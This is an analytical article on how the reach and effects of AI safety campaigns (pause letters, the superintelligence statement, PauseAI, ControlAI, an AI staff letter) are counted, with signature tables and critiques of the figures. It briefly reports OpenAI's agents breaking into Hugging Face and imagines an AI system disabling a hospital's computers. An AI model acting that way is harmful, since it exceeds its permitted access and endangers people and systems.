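# Measuring the reach and early effects of public AI safety campaigns

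## What the campaigns are and how their reach and effects are measured

Public AI safety campaigns try to win popular and political support for pausing, slowing or prohibiting the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most began in 2023 or later. They warn most often about superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and argue that nobody yet knows how to control it. Some campaigns address the public, some lobby parliaments and some protest outside the offices of AI companies, so they publish different kinds of figures about themselves.

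The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014, campaigns mainly through open letters. In March 2023 it asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit founded in 2022, published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement does not mention a pause, so signing it does not show support for one.

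PauseAI began in 2023 as an online chat server set up by Joep Meindertsma, and has grown into a federation of national groups in more than fifteen countries. According to da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, it demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, "ultimately anchored in a binding international treaty". (Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, and the post is partly an appeal for funds.) PauseAI US is a separate legal entity from the other PauseAIs, according to its founder, Holly Elmore, in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. She founded it after the 2023 letter, and PauseAI's page of legal details dates its registration in California to January 2024. According to her profile on the Future of Life Institute's page *Holly Elmore*, PauseAI US also wants an international treaty to pause frontier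 development until there is representative oversight and the work can go on safely. Because the names are so similar, a member or phone call credited to "PauseAI" may belong to either organisation.

ControlAI, a non-profit active since 2023, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence and puts much of its effort into briefing lawmakers in person. Stop the AI Race, a project of former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, has marched in San Francisco since March 2026. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) quotes the campaign's single demand from its website, that the head of every major AI laboratory should publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. By September, the marchers' demands had grown to a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules exist, and a global treaty, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in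 San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). In November, enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*, citing the AFP news agency, reported that they were asking for a treaty between the United States and China that would ban superintelligence. A pause generally means a temporary or conditional halt in developing more capable frontier AI, but each campaign and poll sets its own conditions, and Stop the AI Race set three different ones within a year.

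Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. In Pull The Plug's *About Us*, the group describes itself as neither against technology nor anti-AI, and asks the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people are informed by experts, and to carry out whatever the assemblies decide. It differs from the other campaigns in that an assembly could decide against a pause. New groups are still forming. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists launched Irreplaceable in August 2026, and by October it was organising walkouts across 50 American cities and campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

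### Reach and effect

A campaign's reach is the number of people it has contacted or moved to a recorded act, such as signing or marching. Its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, called the counterfactual, but they can estimate it, sometimes well.

A hypothetical petition for an AI pause usually collects 1,000 names a week. One Monday, an AI system disables a hospital's computers, and the story leads the news for days. On Tuesday, the organisers email everyone on their list and release a video. By Sunday, 10,000 people have signed. The 10,000 names are the petition's reach. The effect of the emails and video is the number of those people who would not have signed without them. That number could be 6,000 or 200, and the list of names is not enough to work it out.

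The hospital incident is a news shock, an event outside the campaign's control that quickly changes attention or opinion. It frightened people into signing and also prompted the organisers' burst of work. Anyone who compares the busy week with a quiet one will therefore credit the emails with some of the signatures the incident caused. This is confounding, in which a third factor drives both the campaign activity and the outcome under study.

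Suppose a pollster surveys people before and after a campaign. Support for an AI pause is 60% both times, but the share of people who name AI among the country's most important problems rises from 3% to 9%. Salience, the importance people give an issue compared with others, has risen, and the pollster would have missed this by asking only about a pause.

A week in September 2026 closely resembled the invented one. According to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *Pull the plug*, about 100 volunteers a week signed up with PauseAI after OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face, and 681 signed up in the week when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which may have brought in some of the 681, but it is impossible to tell how many from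 the figure alone.

### The chain from exposure to outcome

Several steps lie between a person's first sight of a campaign message and a new law, and different people keep the count at each.

| Step | The count | Who keeps it | The usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing a message | Views, likes, leaflets | Online platforms, campaigns | Repeat views pass for new people, bought views for interest |
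| Signing | Names on a letter or petition | Campaigns, petition sites | The same person signs twice, or signs several appeals |
| Joining | Members, volunteers, subscribers | Campaigns | People who have drifted away stay on the list |
| Turning up | Heads at a march | Organisers, reporters, police | A peak figure and a whole-day total pass for the same thing |
| Contacting a lawmaker | Emails, calls, meetings | Campaigns, often from supporters' own reports | One person sends many emails; some calls go unreported |
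| Change in opinion or salience | Survey answers | Polling firms, sometimes with a campaign as client | Question wording moves the answer; a campaign takes credit for the news |
| A lawmaker's public position | Signatures, speeches, votes | Campaigns, parliamentary records | A meeting passes for agreement |
| Change in law or company conduct | Statutes, company policies | Governments, companies, the press | A campaign claims a change that was coming anyway |

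Campaigners usually hope the steps will happen in this order. But people can skip steps, and a minister may act on a briefing that no voter has heard of.

The numbers at the top of the table are the largest but the least informative. According to ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, the organization helps hundreds of thousands of people understand the risks of superintelligence. A campaign can count the people it contacted, but it needs a survey to find out whether they understood anything. View counts are also harder to interpret when a campaign pays for them, since a million bought views mainly show that it had the budget. PauseAI has so far relied on press coverage it did not pay for, though da Rui and Fournes list paid campaigns among the things they would start if they had about $3.5 million a year. Hardly anyone counts unpaid exposure. For example, da Rui and Fournes report that newspapers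 including the Wall Street Journal and the Guardian illustrated articles on public worry about AI with pictures of protesters' pause placards, but there is no figure for how many readers noticed.

Signatures look firmer because each has a name attached, but a list can combine two kinds of support. On the Future of Life Institute's site, the banner for the Statement on Superintelligence first mentions the researchers, faith leaders, policymakers and actors who have signed, then invites the reader to join them. The first group provides elite endorsement, public backing whose weight comes from who the signers are, while the support of readers who accept the invitation gets its weight from their number.

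When a campaign asks supporters to do several things, the same person can be counted more than once. In February 2026, PauseAI had a petition addressed to an AI summit in India. PauseAI Global's update *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026) asked people who had signed to share the petition and email their country's AI policymakers. Da Rui and Fournes later reported thousands of signatures and thousands of emails from that campaign. Adding the two totals would not give the number of people who took part, because a supporter who both signed and emailed would be counted twice, and one who wrote to several politicians would be counted once for each email.

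Membership lists are also unreliable, because they grow more easily than they shrink. PauseAI describes its community as thousands of supporters and volunteers. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a much more useful estimate for the British branch, of about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes and maybe 100 who will fairly reliably turn up when asked. Joining is also an imperfect sign of agreement. In a comment under da Rui and Fournes's post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia guessed that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances around AI. This is one volunteer's impression, though he has little reason to exaggerate.

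Marches raise the same doubt. When several groups marched together through London in February 2026, Transformer estimated 300 people at the peak and Pull the Plug estimated 500 over the whole day, so the figures may both be right. The marchers' aims are harder to establish than their number. According to PauseAI's press release (2026), they demanded that company heads publicly support a pause. Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators angry about the copying of their work, and people worried about data centres and water. Da Rui and Fournes write that participants who came because of present-day harms had come to agree on the pause by the end of the closing assembly, but both were among the organisers, and no one seems to have surveyed the participants.

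Records of contact with lawmakers are thin, although emails and calls are discrete acts that should be easier to record. PauseAI US claims over a thousand calls from constituents to their representatives, and explains on a fundraising page that these are only the calls people reported to it, which it logs in a Google form. The total therefore leaves out unreported calls and would include any that were reported but never made. PauseAI US also says on the page that 500 of the calls went toward "successfully preventing" federal preemption, a law that would have overridden the states' own AI rules. The 500 calls are evidence of reach, but showing that they had an effect on the outcome would require some estimate of what Congress would have done without them.

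PauseAI had even less data. In 2026 it began to use Activoice, a tool that lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes write that the first campaign with it produced their first actual participation numbers, and that "we previously had no way of tracking them". By then the organisation was almost three years old and had run protests, petitions and letter-writing in several countries without being able to tell how many people had taken part. A system for logging contacts and replies was still being built in the middle of 2026. Without a baseline from 2023 to 2025, no one can work out PauseAI's conversion rate in those years (the share of people approached who then took the step it asked for) or check how fast participation grew.

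### Why one step cannot stand in for another

The recorded cases suggest that a figure for one step is a poor substitute for a figure for the next, even when the next has not been measured. In September 2026, a Pull the Plug activist climbed on a chair at a London AI conference and gave a speech. The clip drew 153,000 likes on Instagram, according to Formosa Deportiva's repost. The group had about 300 members. Even if all of them had joined because of the clip, which is certainly false, that would be about 500 likes per member, and a clip with a million views could still bring in no members.

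Lawmakers can support a campaign even when few people turn out for it. In 2025, 60 lawmakers signed an open letter from PauseAI's British branch to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A PauseAI protest that summer attracted "just a few dozen people", according to Transformer. The signatures are a real achievement for a small group, but they are not evidence of mass support.

The number of briefings also doesn't measure persuasion. ControlAI reports that it briefed over 200 parliamentarians and built a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. Dividing the second figure by the first to get a conversion rate of 55% would be wrong, because the 200 may not all be British, and some of the 110 may have signed without a briefing or held the view beforehand.

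For the last step, from a politician's position to what a government or company does, campaigns can most often show only the order of events. Press coverage of the Hassabis letter established that Google DeepMind had not given Britain's AI Security Institute, the state body that tests new models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. Da Rui and Fournes note that the institute did get early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The letter may have shamed the company into giving access, but the dates fit equally well with the company having planned it all along.

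In making PauseAI's case for mass campaigning, Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians who accept the argument about AI risk still do nothing because no voters reward them for acting, and that a visible constituency would change this. Their evidence from the field is a conversation in Brussels in February 2026 with Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them and asked for more public support. One conversation is weak support for a general theory of how politicians behave, and asking for more public support may be a polite way to decline. The conversation does illustrate a measurement problem, since her agreement would not appear in any count of signatures, speeches or votes.

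## The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

The oldest signature counts in these campaigns date from the spring of 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause and, two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction. The institute let anyone sign, while the Center chose which names to publish. The two texts also differed greatly in content.

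### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called for a public and verifiable six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Signing the letter also meant endorsing a legislative programme that included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm caused by AI.

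According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signers had no part in drafting it. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who surveyed early signers for *Why They're Worried*, write that the institute approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. Everyone else could sign through a form on the website.

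Bengio and Russell signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari, Stability AI head Emad Mostaque and Elon Musk. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also signed, but nobody from OpenAI did, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*.

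The open form also let people sign for somebody else. Forged names appeared even before the letter's release, because someone shared the embargoed text on social media. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* describes an early version with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates at the top of the list, which made it look as if Altman wanted his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake, and that staff had removed them and tightened their vetting. Altman's name later reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Vice also reported forged entries for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute kept collecting signatures but eventually stopped displaying new ones while it checked the backlog.

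In 2023 the Future of Life Institute told Vice that it had verified signatories through direct communication, but its notice on the list and its FAQs vouched only for the names near the top. Readers therefore had much less reason to trust an unfamiliar name further down than a prominent one such as Bengio's. The institute now says that every name published on its open letters goes through email confirmation, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It labels a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has publicly declared support.

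The backlog also makes early growth in signatures hard to track. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signers on 29 March, and the later figures do not rise consistently.

| When | Signatures | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | Over 1,100 | Fortune |
| The week of release | More than 30,000 | Vice |
| 31 March 2023 | More than 1,800 | Reuters |
| Within two months | Over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
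| August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |

The small figures probably count only the names on display, while the 30,000 probably counts everything the institute had received. Struckman and Kupiec give no source for their 50,000, which may include entries that the institute later removed. In FAQs dated 31 March, the institute claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which is more than Reuters' total for that day. The institute kept updating the page, so these numbers may be from a later date. If Vice's figure is roughly right, the letter collected most of its names within days, during heavy press coverage, and few in the three years since.

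### Why people signed it

Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Their class paper was not peer reviewed, and three-quarters of those they emailed did not take part, but it is the best evidence on what signers meant by signing. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read all of it.

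They did agree that companies were developing AI too fast. Some wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, and others hoped to push regulators to act or get the public's attention. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy with the attention even if the moratorium failed. A few wanted the pause itself or went further. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought it was unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4 at all.

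Many early signers had aims other than a six-month pause, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people wanted or expected one. For the same reason, it would be unfair to call the letter a failure simply because no pause came. The survey covers only experts, though, and members of the public who signed may have meant the demand more literally.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on 30 May 2023. Its 22 words put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It sets no deadline, proposes no policy and requires nothing of companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the organisation wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts held them, so that each would know the others were worried too. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, gave another reason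 in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, saying that people deserve "to know what the stakes are".

Anyone could submit a name to the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety published only those it judged prominent enough, sorted into "AI scientists" and "other notable figures". It confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing ‘Risk of Extinction From AI’* reported more than 300 signers on the first day. A week later the Center wrote of hundreds of signers from over two dozen countries. Growth after that is hard to trace because the statement's list opens with its first signer, Geoffrey Hinton, rather than with a running total like the one on the pause letter's page.

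Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three leading AI laboratories, signed the extinction statement. Meta's leaders did not. The list of signatories also includes the US congressman Ted Lieu, professors at Chinese universities and, in a longer version, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the Center for AI Safety.

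Pranksters forged Altman's and Gates's signatures on the pause letter, but both men did sign the extinction statement. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) pointed out that the 22-word extinction statement was hardly more nuanced. He more likely signed it because it did not call for any action by OpenAI.

### What an open count and a curated list measure

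The pause letter's 31,810 signatures measure its reach. They count the people who heard about the letter, agreed with enough of it to fill in a form and got past the filters. More coverage would have brought more names even if nobody's opinion had changed. The total gives a professor of machine learning and a member of the public equal weight. Nobody knows how many people read the letter and decided not to sign, so the share of readers who signed is unknown, and the signers are not a sample of any country's population.

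The expert and public signatures aren't independent either. Struckman and Kupiec argue that the letter became famous because the experts' names gave it credibility. If they are right, many ordinary signers joined because of the famous ones. The chief executives and professors whom the institute counted would make up about a tenth of the present total, but that share is hard to interpret because a chief executive may head a one-person firm.

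The Center's list is a measure of elite endorsement. Adding 10,000 members of the public to it would have made it longer and probably less persuasive. It is no evidence of mass support. It also cannot show what share of experts agreed, because the Center has not said how many people it asked or how many refused. (The lists also overlap, since Bengio, Russell and Mostaque are on both.)

The wording matters as much as how the signatures were collected. In a 2025 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety described its extinction statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk, and the pause letter as a call for a specific policy within a set time. Famous people can sign a statement of consensus more easily than a call for a specific policy.

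### The charge of advertising

Some researchers thought the pause letter helped the AI companies. Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of the first paper the institute cited, called it "dripping with #Aihype" in a post that Vice quoted. She had warned about concentrated power and damage to the information people rely on, not about AI becoming too powerful. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that exaggerating what the systems could do would lead companies to lock their models down, which would make real security problems harder to fix. A related commercial complaint is that a company claiming its product could end civilisation is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy.

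The institute replied in its FAQs that current systems were competitive with humans at many tasks, and that many leading scientists thought far more general systems could be built. It conceded that "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this", but said the implications would be profound if they were right. The reply answers the charge of exaggeration but does not address whether the warnings also helped to sell the products.

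The pause letter's demands and signers are better evidence of whether it was advertising. Calling for a halt to training its own next model would be an unlikely way for a company to promote itself, and OpenAI's staff did not sign the letter. Rivals such as Mostaque stood to gain from halting OpenAI, though he also said publicly that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

The suspicion fits the extinction statement better, because it required nothing of the companies. Of the first 50 names on the Center's page, 20 are people with positions at companies that develop AI, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the other 30 were academics with no obvious product to promote, so marketing can't explain the whole list, though it may explain some of the company signatures.

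### What followed

Both texts made news around the world. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) lists coverage of the extinction statement on the front page of the New York Times and in ten other outlets. It also records three official responses. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". Asked about it, the White House press secretary said that the risks of AI had to be dealt with before anyone could seize its opportunities. The president of the European Commission quoted the one-sentence statement in full in her State of the Union address.

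These responses show that the statement reached people in power, which few campaigns can show so clearly. The Center also claims that it "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders". The best evidence for this is the Commission president's speech, because she chose to quote the sentence, but quoting a warning does not commit anyone to a policy. Sunak promised only to look at the issue, and a press secretary has to answer questions. In its newsletter a week after the statement, the Center also cited a new American research plan that called for work on existential risk, but officials must have drafted most of that plan before the statement appeared.

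The institute makes similar claims for the pause letter. It says that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, used the letter to urge member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles. It also notes that, in the same week, another organisation asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The timing is weak evidence of the letter's influence, because GPT-4 had come out that month and could have prompted the request. By April, a poll of Americans mentioned the letter in its question.

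PauseAI is the pause letter's most traceable result. It appeared two months after the letter and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to Fortune (2026), the letter inspired the group's name, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, might have started a similar group without the letter, but the letter evidently shaped this one.

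The laboratories did not adopt the pause the institute had asked for, and governments did not impose one. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the letter, told Struckman that the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious and that he thought they had slowed down. He added that it was "impossible to know whether they would've rushed even faster" without it.

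## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and the 2026 letter by AI company staff

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter that was much shorter than its pause letter and more demanding. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Unlike the pause letter, which asked for six months, the statement has no end date, and it does not specify who would decide when both conditions had been met.

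In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter with much more modest requests than the institute's statement. The statement has over fifty times as many signatures, but the letter's signers work for the companies building the systems in question, and researchers can estimate what share of those companies' employees signed.

### The signature curve

The institute released its statement on 22 October and announced more than 15,000 signatures that evening. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, soon reported more than 29,000, and the blog post *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* counted 32,214 within days. The next figure is "almost 65,000", from the text of the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, despite its title. The newsletter is undated but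 describes a deadline of 21 November as three weeks away, so it probably dates from around 31 October.

| When | Signatures | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Over 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Soon after release | More than 29,000 | Turning Point USA |
| Within days of release | 32,214 | *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* |
| By November 2025 | Over 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
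| About 31 October 2025 | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| 26 July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute |

On these figures, the statement had about 91% of its July total within ten days of release. There is no count for 22 November, but the share for the first full month should be at least as high. Over the nine months after those ten days, the total grew by about 6,400, or roughly 730 a month. The July total includes 5,000 names that Ekō, an online campaigning group, collected for the same petition. If the institute added those names after October, its own form gained about 160 a month.

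Someone who took the Center for AI Safety's "over 50,000" as the count at the end of October would conclude that 70% of the names came early and that the statement then gained about 2,400 a month. The Center's figure is correct as a minimum, but treating it as the actual count makes the early burst look smaller and the later growth look faster than they were.

The pause letter also seems to have collected most of its names within days, probably for similar reasons. The Associated Press, Fox, CNBC and the Guardian covered the statement. The institute also had more than 60,000 newsletter subscribers it could ask to sign, and the YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to do so. Nobody has published a breakdown of where the signers came from, so it is unknown how many were already on the institute's mailing list.

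The slow growth since then doesn't show that support fell, because each person can sign only once and the most interested people sign early. The total also wouldn't change if half the signers changed their minds, unless they asked the institute to remove their names.

### A second total

In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed a much larger number beside the statement, 134,015, and it showed the same number in June. A live counter would surely have changed in four months. The list also dates the statement to 22 September 2025, a month before its release, so whoever maintains it may not be checking the entries closely.

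The figure of 134,015 could count every form submitted, including those later removed by the institute's email confirmation and duplicate filters. About half the submissions would then have failed these checks, which is a high share, though pranksters did flood the pause letter with forged names. The figure could also include signatures from petitions by partners other than Ekō, or it could be a mistake. No public information shows which explanation is right, so the figure can't be used as a count of signers.

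Anyone who used that figure would conclude that signatures more than doubled between the end of October and February, then stopped rising. According to the figure on the statement's own site, they rose by about a tenth in nine months. A total therefore needs a definition that explains whether it counts people or submitted forms, whether the signers confirmed their names, and whose petitions it includes.

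### Who signed

The institute issued its press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), when it launched the statement, although the release is now dated March 2026. It lists as signers the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Other signers include a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI and the musician will.i.am.

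The total number of signatures doesn't show this range. The counter would still read 71,390 if every signer were a computer scientist, or if every signer were a Democrat. The range matters to politicians who worry about whom they would be seen agreeing with. A Republican who fears looking like an ally of the left can point to Bannon, and a Democrat can point to Rice.

Campaigners also seek out a broad range of signatories. According to *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, an Associated Press report published by Castanet, the organisers included Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck among the signatories to try to appeal to Trump's movement. The signatures of these two prominent conservatives do not show how many of their listeners agree with them.

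The Center for AI Safety described the signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and took this as a sign that opinions were changing. The first claim is plausible, but the list is weak evidence for the second. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had all signed at least one of the 2023 texts. Bannon and Rice may have held the same views in 2023, when perhaps nobody asked them. (The Center also cited a poll that the institute released with the statement.)

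The signers interpreted the demand differently. Russell wrote that it simply required adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, thought that superintelligent machines were "completely unnecessary", which sounds more like an objection to building them at all. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and sells advertising. Although they all agreed on a short text, they probably would have disagreed about when to lift the ban.

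Still, campaigners have made more use of the signatories' names than of the number of signatures. In March 2026, Bannon, Beck, Bengio and Russell backed a declaration of 34 principles for AI, along with the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The institute's founder, Max Tegmark, helped coordinate it. In September, ControlAI's Miotti argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that political momentum for a ban was growing. As evidence, he cited the signatures of Bannon, Rice and the retired chairman, but didn't mention the total number of signatures.

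Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objected to the statement because it gave no details of how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Nine months later Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, signed a letter calling for work on those details.

### What the company staff asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, with support from the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They feared that this could speed up progress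 beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition would stop any company or country from slowing down alone.

The Statement on Superintelligence would immediately prohibit the development of superintelligence, while the staff letter would let companies continue at full speed as governments prepared a way to slow them later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for tools to slow development if that ever became necessary.

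The staff letter's weak wording let people with very different views sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. But Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Adding the staff signatures to a count of people who support a pause or a prohibition would therefore overstate that support.

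Campaigners for a ban weren't satisfied either. Miotti argued that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, called the staff letter the most important open letter in years, but also quoted a criticism from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares thought that phrases such as "may need" and "emerging risks" hid how much danger some signers saw. He is probably right, but fewer people would have signed a blunter letter, and the most senior might have been the first to decline.

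### How many employees signed

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signers of the staff letter on launch day. The count reached 1,273 two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The launch-day count was 86% of the 2 August total, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence had only about a fifth of its July total when the institute announced its first count. The organisers of the staff letter presumably gathered most of their names privately before launch, so the launch-day count mainly measures how well they recruited.

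The number of possible signers is much easier to estimate for a staff letter than for a public petition. Thezvi quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, who on the evening of the launch searched the letter's site for each company's name and compared the results with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
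| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn relies on people to update their own profiles, and a text search also finds company names in signers' comments. The Google row is even less reliable because its staff figure is far too low for the whole of Google, but its signers include people outside DeepMind, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. The share of DeepMind's staff who signed may be lower than 1.9%, and the share of Google's staff is certainly much lower.

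It is also debatable who should count as an insider. The launch-day list, which akrolsmir (2026) copied to GitHub in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta. They know their companies from the inside but have no special knowledge of whether AI research is about to run out of control. A count of research staff alone would be more informative, but nobody seems to have made one. Thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people and that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed.

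The other 96% didn't necessarily disagree. Some may not have seen the letter on its first day, and others may have disliked the wording or worried about their jobs. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign after it dismissed Sam Altman. Staff at an AI company can evidently sign in very large numbers when they all hear of a letter and feel their own future depends on it.

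### What a signature cost

A member of the public can sign the institute's statement in a minute at almost no risk, but an employee who publicly asks for the means to slow down an employer's main business may annoy the people who decide on pay and projects. Of the letter's 1,134 launch-day signers, 267 stayed anonymous, which suggests that nearly a quarter saw some risk in being named.

Signing was much harder at some companies than at others, though. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did several of its co-founders, so an Anthropic employee who signed was siding with management. This may partly explain why almost half the names on launch day came from Anthropic, although the company also attracts people who worry about AI risk. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed too. Thezvi noted that xAI, Elon Musk's company, was conspicuously missing. Signing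 would probably have taken more courage there than at Anthropic.

Leo Gao signed both letters. He signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, but the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta did not, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*. Some of the most senior people at his company joined him in signing *Pacing the Frontier*.

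The companies' support made it even easier to sign after the launch. Anthropic wrote on X, "We support this petition". OpenAI wrote more vaguely that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government on tools for doing so. Thezvi counted both as endorsements, but OpenAI's post reads more like agreement with the general idea. Neither company promised to slow down, so the endorsements required little of them.

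Verifying signers' identities matters more for a staff letter than for a public one, because the signatures mean little if the signers don't work where they claim to. Le360 described the signers as verified, but it is unclear how the organisers checked them. The organisers knew who some of the pseudonymous signers were. An OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had decided the pseudonym was "cooler". Readers have to trust the organisers about the anonymous signatures, since colleagues can't challenge a false entry as they could if it gave a real name.

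### After the incidents of summer 2026

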